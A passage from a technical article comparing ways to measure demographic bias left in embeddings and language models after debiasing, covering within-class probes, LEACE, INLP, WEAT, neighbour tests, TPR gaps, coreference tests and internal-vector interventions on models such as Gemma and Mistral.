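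One debiasing method, orthogonalisation, made the leakage worse. Other researchers had proposed it for medical images. It subtracts from each vector the part that the attribute predicts, which shifts everyone with a tube one way and everyone without one the other way. The overall difference between these groups is largely a difference in diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis the shift is too large and moves the two groups further apart. The neural network's AUROC within diagnoses rose from 0.877 on the original vectors to 0.944 after orthogonalisation.

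### Face photographs

He and colleagues ran the same comparison on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of labels, such as smiling and high cheekbones. They describe these attributes as proxies for sensitive attributes. At least three pairs use "Male" or "Young" as the attribute, but the main results are averages over all 85 pairs.

After LEACE, neural networks reached AUROCs of 0.863 to 0.903 on new people, compared with 0.538 to 0.554 for linear probes. Their AUROCs within task classes were almost the same, at 0.860 to 0.900. LEACE left at least 91.5% of the original conditional leakage in place.

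The overall and within-class AUROCs differed by only about 0.003 on average, because most of these pairs are weakly associated. The difference was larger for more strongly associated pairs, but removing the most strongly associated pair, smiling and high cheekbones, roughly halved this trend. The photographs therefore provide much weaker evidence than the X-rays that conditioning on the task changes the conclusion about separability.

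Task-conditional LEACE also helped less here. Among the third of pairs with the strongest associations, it removed about two thirds of the linear task loss that came from comparing people in different groups. Among the third with the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one. Across all pairs, the improvement wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. An organisation whose task and protected attribute are nearly unrelated has little reason to switch from LEACE to the task-conditional version.

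### Other erasers on the biographies

Pont and Garth provide the most direct evidence about a demographic attribute. The table gives their results for surgeons and nurses, with gender leakage converted to balanced accuracy. The overall linear probe for gender scored below 55% on every erased version.

| Method | Accuracy for occupation | Gender, within each occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 96.8% | 99.3% |
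| INLP | 71.7% | 88.8% |
| LEACE | 76.6% | 97.5% |
| Obliviator | 75.1% | 93.2% |
| KRaM | 68.2% | 79.4% |
| TCR, then LEACE | 94.7% | 97.9% |
| TCR alone | 92.7% | 95.9% |

TCR is Pont and Garth's own method. Before LEACE is applied, it trains a network to transform the vectors so that erasing gender harms occupation prediction less. This raises occupation accuracy from 76.6% to 94.7%. It does not make gender less separable within occupations, and Pont and Garth say that their results concern task performance at equal linear leakage, not complete removal.

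KRaM hid gender best but also lost the most information about occupation. Obliviator probably ran well below its full strength, because Pont and Garth chose the settings with the best task performance among those with low overall linear leakage. That would help explain why its 93.2% looks poor for an eraser designed to stop nonlinear probes.

Surgeons and nurses are an extreme pair. Leakage was lower on tweets with dialect-based race labels, where the task was to detect whether a tweet had mentioned another user. Within task classes, linear probes for race had a balanced accuracy of 81% on the original vectors and 69% after LEACE, still far above the overall result, which was again below 55%.

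### Running the test within each class

The within-class test follows the usual procedure for a probe, with a few changes:

1. Count the people in every combination of group and task label, and calculate the ceiling.
2. Check that every combination is well represented in each part of the data.
3. Train a separate probe for each task label, or one probe that also receives the task label as an input.
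4. Calculate the AUROC separately for each task label. Pooling the scores first would compare nurses with surgeons and let occupation back into the result.
5. Average these AUROCs, weighting each by its number of pairs (women times men), and report the separate figures too.
6. In the permutation test, shuffle the group labels only among people with the same task label.

The choice in step 3 can change the result. A single linear probe uses the same gender direction for nurses and surgeons, even if it receives the occupation as an input. It therefore misses an axis on which female nurses score higher than male nurses but female surgeons score lower than male surgeons. Separate probes for each occupation would find it, but each has fewer people to learn from. With enough data, they are the safer choice. A neural network that receives the task label is also worth running, because it can learn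 different patterns for different labels.

The smallest cell usually limits the test. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the one-sided 5% level, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.60 within a class needs roughly 100 test people from each group in that class, and one with a true AUROC of 0.55 needs about 410. If one group is much larger than the other, the smaller group needs only about half as many.

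For each combination of labels, He and colleagues required at least 50 items to fit the eraser. To score the attack, they required at least 20 X-rays or 100 face photographs in each test fold. Twenty is a bare minimum, because the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.09 with 20 people in each group. Fitting a conditional eraser takes far more than 50 items. The direction for patients without a collapsed lung was estimated in 768 dimensions from about 100 images with a tube. Under the earlier formula for the difference an eraser leaves behind, a linear score perfectly aligned with that difference could reach an AUROC of about 0.97 on new patients. A real attacker would do much worse, but the eraser's guarantee offers little protection outside the fitting data.

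A task with 28 occupations has 56 combinations of occupation and gender, and some will have too few examples to test. An evaluator can merge similar occupations, but then differences between the merged occupations count as conditional leakage. Leaving out the affected occupations is simpler, but the report should list them.

### Choosing between an overall and a within-class test

The overall test is the right one when recipients shouldn't be able to infer the group by any route, including through the task. This applies to an organisation that publishes vectors for general use. If the vectors reveal that someone is a nurse, and therefore probably a woman, that counts as a leak. Passing the test requires giving up some task performance, at least for linear models.

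The within-class test suits vectors released for a specific task when recipients may know or predict the task label. Someone who knows a person's occupation can guess their gender from it, whatever the developer does to the vectors. But the developer can control whether the vectors reveal more about gender than the occupation does. The overall AUROC and the ceiling are still worth reporting, so that readers can see how much the task label reveals about group membership.

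Conditioning on the task label also assumes that the label is fair. Suppose the task is to predict past hiring decisions, and the employer preferred men. A within-class test compares women and men who received the same decision, so it treats the link between gender and hiring as legitimate. The vectors could pass the test and still predict every discriminatory decision the employer made.

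## Comparing the tests with other measures of bias

Probes and k-means measure how easily a group can be identified from the vectors, but not which stereotypes the vectors contain or whether a system treats anyone worse because of them. Association and neighbour tests check the vectors for stereotypes, while decision-based measures compare a finished system's results for different groups. Any of these can contradict a probe's result, even on the same vectors.

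### Association tests

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests for one stereotype at a time, for instance that career words are closer to male names and family words to female names. With male names in list $A$ and female names in list $B$, the association of a word $w$ is

$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \cos(w,b).$$

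The effect size compares the career words, $X$, with the family words, $Y$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}.$$

To get a p-value, the evaluator divides the career and family words into two new lists in every possible way and counts how often the difference in association exceeds the original one.

A probe that separates stereotypically male from stereotypically female words could be using their associations with sport, science or anything else that differs between the two groups. WEAT identifies which stereotype is present, but only for the words on its lists, and those lists are usually short.

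WEAT is also a linear test, although its formula doesn't look like one. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling them to length one. If $\hat{w}$ is the scaled vector of $w$, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages of the scaled vectors of the male and female names, then

$$s(w,A,B) = \hat{w} \cdot (\bar{a} - \bar{b}).$$

A debiasing method that makes these two averages equal therefore reduces every word's association to zero, even if nonlinear patterns remain. A linear eraser fitted on a vocabulary that includes the names will probably reduce the associations to nearly zero.

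The effect size $d$ is a poor measure of how much debiasing has reduced bias. If debiasing shrinks every word's association to a tenth of its former size, the numerator and denominator of $d$ shrink by the same factor, so $d$ stays the same. Schröder and colleagues also prove that $d$ can be zero even when the words are biased. If career and family words all lean towards men, and by the same amount on average, the numerator is zero. Reporting the association $s$ of each word is safer than reporting $d$ alone, because $s$ is zero only when the word is equally similar to both lists of names.

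### Neighbour tests

Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test uses the share of a word's $k$ nearest neighbours, usually 100, that were male-biased before debiasing:

$$n(w) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{v \in N_k(w)} \mathbf{1}[b(v) > 0].$$

Here $N_k(w)$ is the set of neighbours of $w$ in the debiased embedding, and $b(w)$ is the projection of $w$ on "he" minus "she" before debiasing. The result is the correlation between $n(w)$ and $b(w)$ over a list of words such as professions.

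The neighbour test is close to a nearest-neighbours probe, which also infers a word's label from the labels of the words around it. It can therefore pick up nonlinear patterns that WEAT and linear probes miss. Its weakness is that it labels the neighbours by their bias before debiasing. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of "chemist", which would still count as male-biased after debiasing if it remained close to other scientific professions that used to lean male.

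### One debiased embedding under every test

The word-embedding experiment in the INLP paper offers the best comparison of these measures, because Ravfogel and colleagues ran most of them on the same vectors. They took GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words, labelled the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words by their projection on "he" minus "she", and then ran INLP for 35 rounds.

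| Measure | Before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, accuracy for gender | 100% | 49.3% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | not reported | 85.0% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | not reported | chance |
| V-measure of k-means clusters | 100% | 0.31% |
| WEAT, career and family | strong association | p = 0.855 |
| WEAT, art and mathematics | strong association | p = 0.302 |
| WEAT, art and science | strong association | p = 0.761 |
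| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |

INLP removed gender almost completely according to the linear SVM, k-means and WEAT. These results overlap a lot, so they are not three independent confirmations. A linear SVM and k-means with two clusters both divide the words with a flat boundary, and WEAT measures each word along a single direction. INLP deletes directions, so a method that does well on one of these tests will tend to do well on the others.

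The neural network can combine directions, which explains its score of 85.0%. The neighbour correlation also shows that bias remains after INLP. Squaring the correlations shows that the neighbours' old labels accounted for 73% of the variation in the professions' original bias before INLP and 54% afterwards. The words probably form many small groups by topic, each mostly male-biased or mostly female-biased, scattered so that no single linear boundary separates the two kinds. A neural network can learn where the groups are, and the neighbour test can detect them using only nearby words.

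The RBF-kernel SVM's chance result is unexpected, since that classifier is also nonlinear and should have found at least some of this information. In *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021), an RBF-kernel SVM predicted the original gender label with 74.8% accuracy on GloVe vectors debiased with INLP, compared with 52.9% for a linear SVM. The two experiments used different numbers of words, but the neural network's result shows that the information was also present in the earlier experiment. An unsuitable kernel setting most likely explains the chance result.

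WEAT's result also depends on which words represent gender. The tests in the table used first names. Dawkins instead used pronouns and family words, and measured how strongly 32 adjectives stereotypical of women, such as "lovely" and "hysterical", were associated with words like "she" and "her" rather than "he" and "his". INLP reduced this association from 0.069 to 0.005, which was no longer significant. When stereotypically female and male occupations represented gender, the association fell from 0.064 to 0.017 but remained significant (p = 0.025), meaning that the adjectives were still slightly closer on average to the female occupations than to the male ones. An evaluator who ran only the tests with names or pronouns would have reported no bias because those tests did not detect this remaining association.

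### Gaps in a classifier's decisions

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a class's members that a classifier assigns to that class. For people of gender $z$ in profession $y$,

$$\text{TPR}_{z,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid Z = z, Y = y),$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's answer. The TPR gap for a profession is the women's rate minus the men's. If a classifier recognises 65% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons, the gap is −15 points.

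Researchers summarise the gaps over many professions with the root mean square, which gives their typical size, and with the correlation between each profession's gap and its share of women, which shows whether the gaps follow existing imbalances. When the correlation is strongly positive, the classifier does better on women in mostly female professions and on men in mostly male ones, so an employer who used it to find candidates would probably make the imbalances worse.

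The TPR gap reveals which group loses and by how much, and no probe can do that. But it applies to one classifier on one dataset, and it ignores people whom the classifier wrongly assigns to a profession. It can contradict a probe in either direction:

- A classifier that gives no weight to a gender coordinate can have no TPR gap even if a probe uses that coordinate to predict gender perfectly.
- In the earlier example with all the men at 0 and the women at −2 and +2, the averages are equal, so a logistic probe finds nothing. If these people are all surgeons and the classifier recognises everyone to the right of −1, it recognises all the men and half the women.

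Ravfogel and colleagues measured TPR gaps in a separate experiment on 393,423 biographies in 28 professions. They represented each biography as word counts, FastText word vectors or a BERT vector, and trained a linear classifier to predict the profession. In each round of INLP, they trained the gender classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession, so that INLP would also remove gender differences within professions.

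| Representation | Accuracy for profession | Root-mean-square TPR gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

INLP roughly halved the gaps for FastText and BERT but lowered accuracy by more than five points. Removing "she", "Mrs" and similar words from the text is less effective. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.71 after doing this with word vectors, compared with 0.425 after INLP.

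Some of the remaining gap may be sampling error. If a profession has 100 women and 100 men in the test set and the classifier correctly identifies the profession of 75% of each on average, the measured gap has a standard error of about 6 points. Even a perfectly fair classifier would have a root-mean-square gap of about 0.06 across professions of that size. The gaps measured after shuffling gender labels within each profession are therefore a better baseline than zero.

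The TPR gap can also shrink because a classifier gets worse. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network to tell happy from sad tweets while varying how many of the happy ones were in African-American English. When 80% were, INLP reduced the gap between the two dialects from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. A classifier that guesses at random has no gap, so the gap should be reported together with accuracy. When the happy tweets were split evenly between the dialects, INLP barely changed accuracy and reduced the gap only from 0.19 to 0.16. A gap of that size on balanced data suggests that the link between dialect and sentiment in the training set isn't its only cause.

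### Coreference tests

Coreference resolution means working out which words refer to the same person. In "The doctor hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed", "she" refers to the doctor. A system that links "she" to the secretary has probably used a stereotype. The WinoBias test set, from Zhao and colleagues (2018), contains sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and matching sentences that oppose them. The measure of bias is the system's score on the sentences that fit the stereotypes minus its score on those that oppose them.

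Dawkins built SoWinoBias to test for stereotypes in sentences with no gendered words. "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful" fits a stereotype, because people use "beautiful" more often to describe women and nursing is a stereotypically female job. Swapping the doctor and the nurse gives a sentence that opposes the stereotype. The test has 4,096 sentences of each kind. If the separability that Gonen and Goldberg found causes harm in practice, the harm should appear in a task like this, where the only clues to gender are associations between supposedly neutral words.

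The next table compares the separability of five GloVe embeddings with the gaps, in percentage points, of coreference systems that used them. The RAN method pushes apart neutral words that are close only because of gender. For the last column, Dawkins also trained the coreference system on extra copies of its training text with the gendered words swapped.

| Embedding | k-means accuracy | Linear SVM | WinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap, with swapped text |
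|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 99.8% | 100% | 29.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Gender direction deleted | 79.0% | 92.5% | 7.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 85.3% | 99.1% | 2.3 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN | 80.4% | 95.3% | 19.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 57.1% | 52.9% | 10.0 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

Hiding gender from a linear classifier was neither sufficient nor necessary to reduce the SoWinoBias gap. INLP hid it almost completely, yet the gap rose from 17.4 to 22.4 points. With the swapped text, the system using GN-GloVe had a gap of only 2.4 points, although a linear SVM could still predict the gender labels of its words with 99.1% accuracy.

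The individual numbers may be unreliable. The coreference system also used vectors from the language model ELMo that had not been debiased, so gender associations could enter through them. This matters for RAN, whose WinoBias gap was 19.6 points here but 0.4 in an older system without ELMo. The swapped text also nearly doubled the SoWinoBias gap for the embedding with the gender direction deleted, from 14.3 to 27.0, which is hard to explain except as variation between training runs.

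The test sentences are also flawed because all their adjectives are stereotypical of women. A system that preferred the nurse to the doctor whatever the adjective would get the largest possible gap. Sentences with stereotypically male adjectives would show whether the system really links "beautiful" to "nurse". These problems don't give a reason to think linear guarding predicts the system's bias, but the ranking of the five embeddings could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

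### Whether association tests predict bias in applications

Most early debiasing work assumed that a less biased embedding would give a less biased application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this for WEAT in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, then made many versions of each with more or less bias, either by removing training sentences that fitted or opposed a stereotype or by moving the finished vectors. They used every version to train a coreference system or a hate-speech detector and compared the embedding's WEAT effect size with the gap in the application's precision or recall.

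WEAT scores did not consistently rise with application bias. The two had a moderate positive correlation for English coreference with word2vec, where WEAT and the application test use the most similar words. With fastText, there was no significant correlation. For recall in English hate-speech detection, the correlation was positive after changes to the vectors themselves and negative after changes to the training text. For gender bias in Spanish, there was no positive correlation in any condition.

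Even before any changes, the fastText and word2vec embeddings led to opposite biases on the same English tweets. With fastText, the detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. Their evidence supports that, but they didn't run probes, so it doesn't directly apply to them. They also left out methods that delete a gender direction, because they expected those methods to change WEAT scores without changing bias in the application.

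The follow-up *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) argues that a biased hate-speech detector unfairly removes posts in African-American English, whereas it is unclear whom a high WEAT score hurts. It is also unclear whom high probe accuracy hurts, unless disclosing a person's demographic group is itself the harm.

### Retraining the final layer

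A debiased classifier's encoder may still reveal gender, even though the final layer has learned to ignore it. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested for this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* by retraining the final layer on biased data.

They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, using either the original training data or one of three debiased versions. Subsampling drops biographies until each occupation has as many women as men, oversampling repeats biographies until the numbers match, and scrubbing removes names and gendered words. They then froze the encoder and trained a new final layer on the original data, in which women make up only 15% of software engineers, for example.

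They used description-length probing to measure how easily gender could be read from the vectors. They reported compression, which is how many times shorter the description of the gender labels becomes when the vectors are used. Higher compression means gender is easier to read. In the table, the correlation is between the TPR gap and the share of women in each occupation. The average gap, in percentage points, is the reported sum divided by 28, the number of occupations.

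| Training data | Compression | Correlation, before → after retraining | Average TPR gap, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 8.5 → 8.9 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 7.7 → 9.3 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 5.7 → 7.7 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 7.2 → 7.1 |

Subsampling reduced bias in the model's decisions far more than any other method, cutting the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32. But compression was about the same as without debiasing, and retraining the final layer brought the correlation back to 0.70. The encoder had kept the gender information, but the original final layer gained nothing in training by using it. Oversampling seemed mildly helpful before retraining but proved harmful afterward, as its high compression had suggested.

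In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained only the final layer, on top of a frozen RoBERTa encoder. The correlation was 0.84 with the original data and 0.16 with subsampled data. A probe would have given the same result for both classifiers because they use the same vectors.

Probes are therefore better for predicting how a new classifier trained on the vectors could behave than for describing the existing classifier, though even these predictions are rough. Differences in compression accounted for 5% of the variation in the correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards. Scrubbing produced much lower compression than subsampling, but after retraining the two models had almost the same correlation, 0.71 and 0.70. A contextual version of WEAT did worse, accounting for at most 8% of the variation in any measure of the occupation classifiers' decisions.

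Scrubbing had less effect on decisions than its low compression suggests because it removes gendered words but leaves the gender imbalance between occupations. A probe still predicted gender correctly for 68.8% of the scrubbed biographies, compared with 90.7% of the originals. Even among nurses, "midwife" was one of the best clues that the person was a woman, while "emergency" and "forces" were among the best clues that the person was a man.

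A compression score below that of an untrained encoder does not show that a model is unbiased. A RoBERTa model with random weights had a compression of 5.61, while the model fine-tuned on the original data had a compression of 4.12 but still made clearly biased decisions. Fine-tuning for occupations evidently discards some of the gender information that random layers pass on.

The results for coreference were different. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to resolve pronouns and tested whether a probe could read the stereotypical gender of a profession from its vector. Compression, which is higher when gender is easier to read, was 0.83 for the untrained model, 0.96 for the pretrained one and 1.98 after fine-tuning. Adding training sentences with the genders swapped lowered compression to 1.50 and the WinoBias gap from 6.6 points to 2.3. Retraining the final layer on the original data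 raised the gap to 3.7 points, still well below the 6.1 points of the model trained and retrained without swapped sentences. On this task, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap before retraining and 71% afterwards.

The results for the two tasks probably differ because the probes measured different things. The coreference probe tested for a link between a profession and a gender, which is almost what WinoBias tests. The biography probe tested for the gender of the person described, which a model can encode without connecting it to any occupation. The high correlation for coreference is also based on only four kinds of training data, two with swapped sentences and two without. Models trained with swapped sentences scored low on both measures and the others scored high on both, and two well-separated groups are enough to produce a strong correlation.

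### Language models and their decisions

Researchers have since found similar disagreements in other language models. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied several debiasing methods to BERT and RoBERTa and compared three benchmarks of the models' word predictions with description-length probes. Training BERT-base further with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, improved the scores on all three benchmarks, but the compression of gender in the final layer rose from 23.5 to 24.6.

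The most effective method in the comparison was pretraining BERT-large from scratch on text with gendered words replaced, which lowered the final layer's compression from 23.1 to 12.0. Although this nearly halved the compression, gender was still very easy to read from the model's vectors. Encoding each gender label took about 0.08 bits, up from about 0.04, but would have taken about 1 bit if the vectors had contained no information about gender.

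In larger models, information can be readable but almost unused. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied how Mistral-7B represents 169 demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. In parts of the model, the distances between the groups' vectors resembled the differences between the groups' answers in real surveys, with correlations of up to 0.63. But when the model had to predict those answers, replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed its prediction by less than 2% of the prediction's error. A linear probe on 128 numbers from a single part of the model came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers.

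Robbani also altered the model's internal vectors to see which groups' predicted answers would change. The clearest effect was for a combination of attributes that the model represented poorly, while the best-represented combination showed no significant effect. So the attributes that a probe detects best may not be the ones that matter for the model's behaviour. This model had not been debiased, and using group information would make it more accurate at its task of predicting survey answers. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether the model uses group information, not whether it is unfair.

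Comparing mortgage decisions is a more direct way to test for harm. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names, with no detectable difference between the rates. The average difference between the model's internal vectors for the two sets of applications grew from layer to layer, peaked just before the final layer and then almost vanished.

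They then took 32 approved applications with White names and added a multiple of this average difference to the vectors in the middle layers, moving them towards the average for Black names. At 40 times the average difference, nearly all the approvals became denials. Moving rejected applications with Black names in the opposite direction rarely produced approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, applications with Black names were easier to flip than those with White names, and in Llama-3.1-8B the method didn't work reliably.

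An audit of decisions alone would have missed all of this, but a linear probe, which responds to differences between group averages, might well have caught the internal difference. How worrying it is depends on how realistic the intervention was. The natural difference is only about 1% of the size of a typical vector, so multiplying it by 40 makes a very large change that no ordinary name would produce. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used the differences between names of the same race, which flipped far fewer decisions. Those differences were also much smaller, which may partly explain the weaker effect. Rescaling the control vectors to the same length would have made the comparison fairer.

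Altering a model to remove the information it appears to use can also fail. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) identified neurons that respond strongly to cues of race and ethnicity and reversed the sign of their activations, but the associated biased behaviour persisted. Karvonen and Marks had more success with directions that span many neurons, and their hiring experiment remains the clearest case in which neutralising readable demographic information made a language model's decisions fairer. These results don't support using a probe's accuracy to estimate how biased a model's decisions are. High accuracy is a good reason to test the decisions, and to test them again whenever someone retrains part of the model.

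### Which measures to use

The right combination of tests and other bias measures depends on who will use the vectors and whether the final classifier already exists. Evaluators should always report task accuracy as well, because vectors that have lost information needed for the task can still pass most tests of bias.

| Purpose | Main measures | Further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing debiasing methods | Linear and nonlinear probes on the same held-out items, overall and within each task label | Decision gaps of identical classifiers trained on each method's vectors, over several runs; k-means, WEAT and neighbour tests for comparison with older papers |
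| Releasing embeddings | The strongest of several probes, and bits per label for attackers with little data | Attempts to reverse the eraser; decision gaps of new classifiers trained on biased data; association tests for stereotypes that users are likely to care about |
| Auditing a deployed classifier | Gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and precision on realistic cases; decisions on matched pairs that differ only in the group | Probes on the vectors that feed the final layer, and a repeat of the decision tests after any retraining |
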